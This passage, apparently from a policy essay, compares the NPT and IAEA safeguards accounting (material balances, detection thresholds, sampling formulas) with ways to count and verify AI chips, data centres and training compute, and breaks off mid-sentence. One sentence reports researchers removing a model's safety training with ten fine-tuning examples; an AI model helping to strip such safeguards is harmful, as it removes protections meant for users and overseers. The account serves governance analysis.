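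The five can answer that the article only obliges them to negotiate in good faith, and good faith is hard to disprove. The International Court of Justice considered this obligation in July 1996, after the General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal. The judges split evenly on the question of legality, and the president's casting vote settled it. According to a statement in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1996), the court found that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether doing so would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake.

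The judges unanimously found a duty to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*. The words "bring to a conclusion" are not in Article VI, and they turn a duty to negotiate into a duty to reach a result. An advisory opinion is not binding, but in 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested dozens of bombs, sought a binding judgment against the nuclear powers. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and the court dismissed them in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

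States without nuclear weapons then wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted in July 2017 and took effect in January 2021. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty partly to the court's 1996 opinion, which found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. The treaty provides such a ban, with a single class of member and the same prohibition for all. A nuclear power can join if it destroys its arsenal on an agreed schedule.

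No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty. India had called for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament for decades, but it stayed away from the negotiations and has not signed. The treaty removes the inequality that Trivedi and Singh complained about, but it covers only countries that had no weapons to give up.

### How the 2026 review conference failed

The NPT's members last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked one over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts.

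The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, after four weeks and four drafts. The last draft from its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, still had one sentence in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The sentence stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who spoke to Arms Control Today, the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

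Do told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", but he also called the sentence on Iran a very important reason for the failure, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Both remarks can be true if no delegation had to object formally. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Do chose not to force a public confrontation. He then asked the members to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that. Chatham House doubts that a compromise on Iran would have been enough, because the delegations also disagreed about Ukraine and North Korea. Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, and South Korea objected.

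Formally, then, all three conferences failed over regional conflicts, so they are weaker evidence of a broken disarmament promise than their record suggests. The drafts are stronger evidence. Kimball describes how, in 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to discuss disarmament urgently. The final version called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue" and noted that this could help future arms control talks. The five did not get everything they wanted, since most members insisted on keeping support for the nuclear test ban despite strong American opposition. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the last day, recalls that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 had also hidden wide disappointment with weak drafts. If Washington and Tehran had settled their argument, the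 conference might well have adopted a text that required almost nothing of the five.

### Inspecting only the unarmed

Trivedi proposed to remedy one-sided inspection by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the inspection article. Husain listed West Germany and Switzerland among the other countries that wanted the nuclear powers inspected as well, partly because they feared that inspections would put their own industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, subject to national security. Husain thought this offer largely illusory, since a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. All five powers have since accepted some voluntary inspection.

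The complaint is accurate, but equal inspection would not achieve much on its own. IAEA inspectors check whether civilian material has gone into weapons. A state that may legally build bombs breaks no rule by using material this way, so inspecting its power stations would spread the burden without uncovering a violation. Universal inspection becomes useful once all states have agreed to stop producing material for bombs, and Trivedi had asked for both together. Singh said that India was ready to help negotiate a treaty to end that production. Governments have discussed such a treaty since the 1990s but have never agreed on a text.

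### Why most states accept the inequality

For most countries, the treaty is a good deal even if it is unfair, because it restrains their neighbours. Argentina has more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than from the size of the American arsenal. But the treaty did very little for India. Its most powerful rival, China, already had the bomb and would keep it under the treaty, and its other rival, Pakistan, did not join. Singh's essay is most persuasive on this point, because both neighbours had nuclear weapons when he wrote it, and China had helped Pakistan develop them.

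The treaty's defenders also point out that almost every state has joined it. After five weeks of debate in 1968, Finland's delegate told the UN General Assembly First Committee that the treaty's main purpose had "nearly unanimous support". Apart from North Korea, the states that joined have stayed. Their membership is good evidence that they would rather have this treaty than none, but it doesn't prove that they think it fair. A state that left would alarm its neighbours and lose most of its nuclear trade, and Singh maintained that the nuclear powers had forced the 1995 extension on the rest.

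If every country had an equal right to the bomb and exercised it, those now unarmed would be in more danger than they are today. Ireland began the campaign for a treaty in 1958 with a UN resolution which, as Weiss recounts, warned that more nuclear-armed states would raise tensions and make disarmament harder. *Three Strikes*, a defence of the NPT by the American non-profit NTI, credits the treaty and related measures with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers, but concedes that confidence erodes when the bargain looks one-sided. Singh's argument that all nations' security interests were equally legitimate applied to Pakistan as much as to India, and Pakistan tested its first bomb seventeen days after India's first test of 1998.

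Some critics of the nuclear powers also reject the word "apartheid". Himal, a South Asian magazine, dismissed the claim that India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 to fight nuclear apartheid. It argued that better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had left India safer than ten years earlier, and that the tests contradicted India's long-held view of nuclear deterrence as "abhorrent". Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* takes the sense of unfairness seriously, especially in former colonies, but does not endorse the claims about racism.

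The comparison is poor in other respects. Apartheid classified people by race without their consent, whereas governments chose to join the NPT. The treaty doesn't divide states by race either, since China has always been one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and Germany, Canada and Sweden are among the states without nuclear weapons. South Africa built its bombs under apartheid, then dismantled them and joined the treaty before its first free election. The record does largely support the underlying charge that the treaty treats states unequally and that the stronger ones have not kept their promises.

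### Which countries have the chips

AI hardware is already concentrated in a few countries, although no treaty divides the world into AI haves and have-nots. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. It also cites a 2024 survey of public cloud computing, which found that only 30 countries hosted data centres offering the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 of these cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The survey uses the term "Compute Desert" for countries without any. Frontier models are at least as concentrated, with American companies making the most capable ones and Chinese companies following.

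American export rules have also divided countries into legal classes. A rule issued in January 2025 put eighteen allies in the top of three tiers. India was in the middle tier, with Israel, Poland and Switzerland, and each country in that tier faced a cap on the computing power it could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In August it agreed to let the American firms Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips to China, which had been in the bottom tier, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced similar terms for a more powerful chip, but for 25 percent of the revenue.

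These classes have proved much less permanent than the NPT's. But a country in the NPT's lower class received promises about technology and disarmament, a vote at conferences and a text it could cite against the nuclear powers. The countries in the middle group had no say in the rule that classified them, and one government rewrote the terms several times within a year.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries about a further restriction, a ban on publishing model weights. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, but they can download one with published weights and adapt it on ordinary servers. A ban, he argues, would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies and drive some users to unsupervised channels. His fear is reasonable, but published weights carry their own risk. Gomes himself cites an experiment in which researchers undid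 a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than twenty cents. The attack also worked on a closed model whose owner let customers retrain it, so keeping weights secret is only a partial defence.

Falling prices might solve the problem without any treaty. The cost of running a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Gomes replies that cheap access to somebody else's model does not enable a country to train its own, and that training hardware is still becoming more concentrated. He would rather build the controls into the chips and have bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur help with the checking, so that rich countries do not do it all.

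Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies this criticism to the IAEA as a model for AI. One of his tests, which political theorists call non-domination, is whether the people affected by a decision can effectively contest it. He grades the agency "strained", the third of four grades, because five powers keep weapons they deny to others and the unarmed have little control over enforcement. An AI agency built the same way would presumably have the same problem. But Rost gives the lowest grade, "failing", to AI companies' voluntary commitments, because the companies can rewrite them without asking anyone. Though he admits that these grades are one researcher's judgments, they suggest that an unequal treaty could still be an improvement for governments that currently have no say.

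### Would a limit on AI freeze today's ranking?

The closest AI equivalent of the NPT would let countries that had a frontier model by a certain date keep building them and bar all other countries from starting. The United States and China would qualify, and probably nobody else. None of the main proposals takes this form. The superintelligence treaty proposed in 2025 would cap training runs in the United States and China along with everyone else's, and OpenAI's founders wanted the agency they proposed to supervise any project above a threshold, including their own.

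A common ceiling on training compute is a good answer to the charge of apartheid, and one the NPT's defenders have never been able to give, because it reverses much of the treaty's inequality. If no one may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, a company that has reached the ceiling has to stop there, while a country whose largest model took 10²⁵ operations can still increase its training compute a hundredfold. The limit restrains the leaders first and lets the others catch up. Inspectors would also spend most of their time in the United States and China, because most of the computing power is there.

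However, a country in the Compute Desert could not use its right to reach the ceiling unless somebody sold it chips or computing time. At the working speed of a 2023 chip, 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 chips about nine and a half months. American export rules might therefore matter more to such a country than the treaty would.

Under a ceiling on training, the leading companies would also keep their best weights and unpublished methods, and could go on improving their algorithms within the limit. If governments set the ceiling below the largest models already trained, the owners of those models would have something nobody else was allowed to match, much like the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. For the rule to treat everyone alike, the owners would have to delete those models or share control of them with other countries.

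India has argued both for and against limits that apply to every country. In 1967 Trivedi asked for a halt to production that applied to everyone and accepted that existing weapons would remain for a time. By that standard, a common ceiling on AI training would be fair. In 1998 Singh rejected a rule of this kind, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as a way of ratifying the status quo. The treaty prohibits nuclear test explosions by any member, but it opened for signature only after more than 2,000 tests, nearly all of them by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. A government without a frontier model could make the same objection to a training ceiling that the United States and China accepted once they had the systems they wanted. The two countries would have a better reply if they agreed to the ceiling while it still constrained them.

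The leaders in AI would also have to share control over changing a computing ceiling. Trivedi objected in passing to the veto that the 1967 draft gave the nuclear powers over amendments. A similar veto would matter far more to the leaders in AI, because the ceiling would need regular revision.

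## How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA tracks a country's nuclear material much as a financial auditor would, by checking the country's own records and then examining part of the stock. An auditor can count cash exactly, but plutonium often moves through a plant as a liquid or a powder, and nobody can measure it without some error. The error is too small to matter at most sites, but at the largest plants it exceeds the amount needed for a bomb.

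### Books, scales and seals

The operator of each plant divides the site into zones called material balance areas. Staff must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves a zone. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone and, normally once a year, counts the material actually there. A national authority collects the figures and reports them to the IAEA. It also sends the agency each plant's design so that inspectors can check the building against it.

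Inspectors begin by comparing the ledger with shipping documents, weighing records and laboratory results. The agency also matches each shipment that one site reports with the receipt reported by another. Two plants could still cheat by showing inspectors the same material in turn, so inspectors sometimes visit both at the same time.

Inspectors then check that the material exists and matches its label. They count containers, weigh some of them and hold radiation detectors against them. Plutonium atoms release several neutrons at once when they split, so the number of neutrons arriving together indicates how much plutonium a can holds. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can view through a device above the water to tell real fuel from a dummy. For the most accurate results, they send small samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna,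 where chemists dissolve and analyse them.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it does not keep anyone out. A broken seal does not prove theft, because seals also break by accident. The simplest seal is a wire loop with a uniquely marked fastening. Electronic seals monitor a fibre-optic loop, log every opening and can report to Vienna remotely. Other instruments count fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. If the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors do not have to measure the same material again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge" in its safeguards glossary. Once inspectors lose it, as they did with Iran's enriched uranium in 2025, they have to find the material and measure it again.

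### How much, and how soon

No inspectorate could guarantee that it would notice every missing gram, so the IAEA sets targets for how much missing material it should detect and how quickly. It measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) sets out the deadlines for detecting a loss, which depend on how close the material already is to being usable in a weapon.

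| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Unused uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg | The same | One month |
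| Any of these in spent fuel | The same quantities | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

Nearly two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent for reactor fuel contain 75 kg of uranium-235. About two spent fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor contain a significant quantity of plutonium.

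The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of its bomb. A country starting from nothing would need far longer. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the agency may accept longer deadlines where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Longer deadlines mean fewer visits, but they make the checks on declared plants depend on the agency's confidence that it has not missed a secret one.

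### Material unaccounted for

When an operator takes stock, it compares what it finds with what the ledger shows. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If staff can find only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for. If they find more than 600 kg, the amount unaccounted for is negative, which means the plant has apparently gained material.

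For fuel assemblies and other countable items, the difference between the records and the inventory should be zero, and any other result means somebody has made a mistake or taken something. Most of the sites the agency inspects are reactors and stores that hold such items. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because dust sticks to equipment, solution stays behind in pipes, and some plutonium goes out with waste that is difficult to measure. Measuring instruments also have errors.

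A dishonest state therefore has two options. It can take plutonium and falsify its records, but some containers will then hold less than is written on their labels, and inspectors may discover this by measuring them. Or it can take plutonium, keep accurate records and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for, hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The agency relies mainly on statistics to detect the second method, and they work badly at a large plant.

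### Ten bombs' worth of error

*The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson 2009) uses Japan's Rokkasho plant, where Johnson had headed the IAEA's safeguards project, as its example of a large reprocessing plant. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 percent leaves an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA's own benchmark for such plants is also 1 percent. It dates from the 1970s and remains in the 2022 edition of the agency's glossary.

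The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. The 80 kg is a standard deviation, the usual size of a chance error, and bigger errors are not rare. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the agency would have to ignore any shortfall below about 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If the real loss were exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push the apparent loss below the alarm level half the time. To trigger the alarm with 95 percent probability, the loss has to exceed that level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

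detectable loss = 3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT reached a similar figure, 246 kg, for Rokkasho. A thief who took one significant quantity would have about a 6 percent chance of setting off the alarm, barely more than the 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing was missing.

The 95 and 5 percent figures come from an expert advisory group the IAEA set up in 1975. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the group was too worried about false alarms, and that people have accepted more of them at airports since the September 2001 attacks. But accepting more would not help much. With a false alarm in one year out of five, the detectable loss would still be about 200 kg. Frequent alarms also interrupt production, and staff may ignore them or switch the system off.

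For a time the IAEA dealt with the problem by adopting a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect at each plant. By 1991 it had dropped that goal from its criteria. Lyman says this may have been an attempt to raise standards, but suspects it also hid how poor the results were.

### What happened at real plants

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes how plants in Japan, Britain and France lost track of large amounts of plutonium. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder collected inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle it. By 1994 the plant had 69 kg unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 percent, so even if all 69 kg was still in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not have ruled out that enough for a bomb had been removed. The agency asked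 the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator refused until an American pressure group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on clearing out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg.

A reprocessing plant on the same site had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fragments of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know those amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

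At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak went unnoticed for eight months, although Euratom, the European inspectorate, was supposed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. The first warning came from the plant's safeguards staff, who noticed in the accounts that less material was arriving than the fuel should have yielded. Several of the safety instruments that should have caught the leak were faulty.

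Investigators did not find that anyone had stolen plutonium in any of these cases. The cases are still strong evidence against relying on accounts alone, because for months or years inspectors could not have known whether any had been stolen. The Japanese plants also had a cooperative government. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards called open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success, and a government planning to divert plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate that way.

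Kuperman and colleagues counted only five commercial reprocessing plants in operation in 2012, several of them in nuclear-weapon states. They advised postponing construction of more until inspectors could meet their own targets.

### Closing the books more often

Miller suggested drawing up a balance every week, so that less material passes between stocktakings. If the 8,000 kg is spread over 50 working weeks, 160 kg passes through each week. An error of 1 percent is then 1.6 kg, and the detectable loss falls to 5.3 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. In theory, weekly balances would therefore detect the sudden theft of a significant quantity.

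Stopping a large plant, cleaning it out and measuring its contents takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. This method, called near-real-time accountancy, adds a new error. One of Rokkasho's monitoring systems has an uncertainty of 6 percent. On 100 kg of plutonium in the equipment, that would be 6 kg, nearly four times the error on a week's flow. Thorp's operator and Euratom described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational" in 2001, a few years before the leak.

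Slow theft is also harder to detect. Somebody who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each weekly loss would be only a tenth of the usual error. Adding up the balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but not if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 percent too high every week, since that error again adds up to 80 kg by the end of the year.

Surveillance also narrows the gap, because whoever diverts the plutonium has to get it out of the building. Radiation monitors can cover the exits, seals can show whether someone has drawn solution from a tank, and cameras can film spent fuel on its way to the dissolver. Johnson also recommends random, short-notice inspections. A thief would have to get past these measures as well as the accounting, which makes a diversion riskier than the figure of 263 kg suggests. However, Kuperman and colleagues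 point out that much of a reprocessing plant is a tangle of pipes, valves and pumps that cameras and seals cannot cover.

### How many containers to open

To catch a state that falsifies its records, inspectors have to measure containers, and a large store holds too many to measure them all. The IAEA chooses a random sample, and calculates its size as follows:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, b is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of items the state would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity.

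Take a store of 200 cans, each supposed to hold 1 kg of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight of them, so d is 8. If the agency accepts a 10 percent chance of missing this, b is 0.1:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) = 200 × (1 − 0.7499) ≈ 50

Inspectors therefore need to check only about a quarter of the cans. A sample of that size has a three-in-four chance of missing any one empty can, but about a 10 percent chance (0.75⁸) of missing all eight.

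The agency's formula gives 50.02, which becomes 51 because the agency always rounds up. An exact calculation gives 50. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the formula never overstates the required sample by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

Inspectors have to check more containers when each one holds more material. If each held 8 kg, a thief would need only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 for the same detection probability. The agency can also accept a lower probability. Its glossary lists 90, 50 and 20 percent as common choices, which would require 51, 17 and 6 checks for the 1 kg cans.

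The calculation is valid only if inspectors recognise a falsified can when they measure it. An empty can is easy to recognise, but a state could instead remove 40 grams from each of the 200 cans and still collect 8 kg. Every can would then be 4 percent short, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore give most items in the sample a quick test and a few a much more precise one.

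### Looking for what nobody declared

Even perfect accounts would cover only the material inspectors know about. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and regular inspections throughout the 1980s, while it worked on a bomb at undeclared sites. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the IAEA began looking for ways to tell whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Reforms it began in 1993 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights of access.

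Swipe samples were among the new methods. An inspector wipes a wall, a machine or a ventilation duct with a clean cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory. Handling uranium or plutonium releases particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. Analysts pick out single particles and measure their isotopes with a mass spectrometer. If they find a particle enriched to 60 percent at a plant that has declared enrichment of up to 5 percent, inspectors need an explanation.

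The method is so sensitive that inspectors have to avoid contaminating the samples. They work in pairs with kits assembled in a clean room, and only one of them touches the cloth. Before they enter, they may swipe their own hands and clothes for later comparison. In heavily shielded rooms called hot cells, the plant's staff have to take the sample under an inspector's direction.

A particle can show that a certain kind of work took place, but not how much material it produced. It may also have an innocent origin, such as second-hand equipment that arrived already contaminated. Inspectors must also know which building to swipe. The Additional Protocol provides for sampling air, water and soil over a wide area, but the Board of Governors must first approve the method and its procedures.

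Satellite images help inspectors decide where to look. Analysts compare them with the site plans a state has submitted, and look for new buildings, fresh excavation, cooling equipment or unusual security. A series of images can also show that someone demolished a building or removed soil shortly before a visit. But the images don't show what is under a roof, and a small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

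North Korea was an early test of both methods. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples from the site indicated that it had done so several times over a number of years, and American satellite photographs showed what appeared to be two hidden stores of nuclear waste. Neither method gave the agency a reliable plutonium total, but together they showed that the declaration was false, which an audit of the declared stock could not have done.

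Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol's extra powers were not enough to uncover every secret site. He and his co-authors therefore object when the agency relaxes its checks on declared plants in countries that it believes have no hidden ones.

### Is eight kilograms too much?

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and designers have needed less since. Cochran and Paine (1995) calculated that the same design with only 3 kg would still explode with the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and that a skilled designer could get the same result from 1 kg. They noted that the United States had tested devices with very small amounts of plutonium as early as 1951. Their paper, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut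 its figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg and for highly enriched uranium from 25 kg to 3 kg.

They illustrated the effect with a small fuel factory in which 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, where instruments can measure it to within 10 percent. The error reaches 7.5 kg after five years, which is when the IAEA would first become seriously concerned under the present figure. With a limit of 1 kg, it would have to ask for a clean-out within the first year.

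Bruno Pellaud, the agency's head of safeguards, replied in September 1994 that it had reviewed the figures repeatedly and had never found enough reason to change them, given the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He added that there was some probability of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kg. David Kyd, the agency's spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that it was "in the hands of our member states". He said lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year the agency then spent on inspections.

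Other experts disagreed about whether to lower the standard, and by how much. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime adviser to the American government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, accepted that experts could build a bomb with less plutonium but doubted that terrorists could, and opposed announcing a lower standard. An executive at British Nuclear Fuels' American subsidiary accused Cochran and Paine of trying to shut down reprocessing by making it too expensive.

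The figures have not changed since and are still disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the significant quantity is a planning figure and was never meant as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for planning because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. That estimate may be too high for some sites, because the deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon, which a lower threshold would not change. But each visit would also take longer. In the store of 200 cans, inspectors would have to check 88 at a threshold of 4 kg and 180 at 1 kg, compared with 51 today.

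Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) attribute the low expectations of safeguards partly to the agency's other job, promoting nuclear energy. They also cite the rule against hampering a country's development, which the standard safeguards agreement repeats from the NPT. Member states that want cheap inspections and an undisturbed nuclear industry have two reasons not to change the figure.

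The critics are right about the physics, as Kyd admitted. Governments can legitimately accept a higher risk because of cost, but 8 kg is still not a realistic estimate of what a bomb requires. A lower figure would change little at a plant the size of Rokkasho, where inspectors cannot reliably detect a loss of even 200 kg from the accounts. It would make more difference at stores and small factories, where inspectors could meet a stricter target if governments paid for the extra work.

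## What could be counted and checked in AI

An AI inspectorate would need to count something as scarce and hard to duplicate as plutonium. The candidates are AI chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity they use, training runs, and the resulting model weights.

### Candidates for the role of plutonium

| | Scarce | Visible to outsiders | Countable | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
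| Plutonium, for comparison | Yes | Partly, through radiation and stray particles | Yes, with some error | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes | No | Yes, one by one | Yes |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | No | Yes, at large sites | Yes, by meter | Does not apply |
| Large training runs | Yes | Hardly | Only from the operator's records | Yes, since a repeat costs about as much again |
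| Model weights | Only until someone releases or steals them | No | No | No |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Only a few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make even moderately advanced chips in 2023. An agency could register each chip at the factory and track it until it is scrapped. This would be easier than accounting for nuclear material at a reprocessing plant, because chips can be counted one by one, while some of the nuclear material sticks to the inside of pipes. But chips give off no radiation, so a radiation detector at a border cannot find them,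 and a pallet of them looks like any other electronics.

Some chips are much faster than others, so the agency would also need a common unit for counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Like the significant quantity, the unit reduces several properties to one number. Memory and the connections between chips also matter, especially for running models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

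Large data centres are the easiest to find. *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how Epoch AI already tracks their construction using satellite images and permits. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 700,000 H100s, could draw 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. By November a SpaceX site in Tennessee had overtaken it. An inspectorate would also have few owners to deal with, since five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. However, satellite images do not show how many chips a building holds or what they are being used for.

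Electricity use gives a rough answer to the first of those questions. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 160 megawatts, and every large site already has a meter. But a power reading cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would cause a false alarm. Power readings also miss small training runs. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

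Most proposals would limit training runs, but a run is an event that leaves little trace outside the building. Software can recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, though nobody was trying to disguise anything. The companies know how much compute they used for each model, and *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that they could publish the figures immediately.

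Model weights are the worst candidate for counting and checking, because they are only data. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may help their owners notice someone copying them out. Brundage wants inspectors to watch for stolen weights as well as missing chips, but they would have to catch every theft, since one copy is enough to make any number of others.

### Working out the size of a run

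Ideally, a treaty would restrict dangerous models directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of training compute as a stand-in, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write the better rule. Inspectors can calculate that amount from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × duration

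Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 30 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

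Inspectors could count the chips and look up their speed, though a treaty would have to specify the type of arithmetic, since many chips run twice as fast with less precise numbers. Only the operator knows the utilisation. At 30 percent the run comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50 percent to 3.9 × 10²⁶. Inspectors checking a ceiling do not need the exact figure, because even at full utilisation the chips could have performed only 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. They could therefore confirm that the cluster had stayed below 10²⁷ from the chip count, chip speed and number of days, without examining the software.

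The rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token provides a cross-check. By that rule, training a model with a trillion weights on 52 trillion tokens takes the same 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer declared only 26 trillion tokens, half the chips' work would need an explanation. This is the nearest AI equivalent of comparing a nuclear plant's ledger with its stock. It is less exact because developers also use their chips for experiments, and some models use only part of their weights for each token.

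### What a 1 percent error would leave out

Nobody has an official count of the world's AI chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If an inspectorate missed 1 percent of the chips sold, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be outside its accounts. With the same speed, utilisation and duration as before, they could perform

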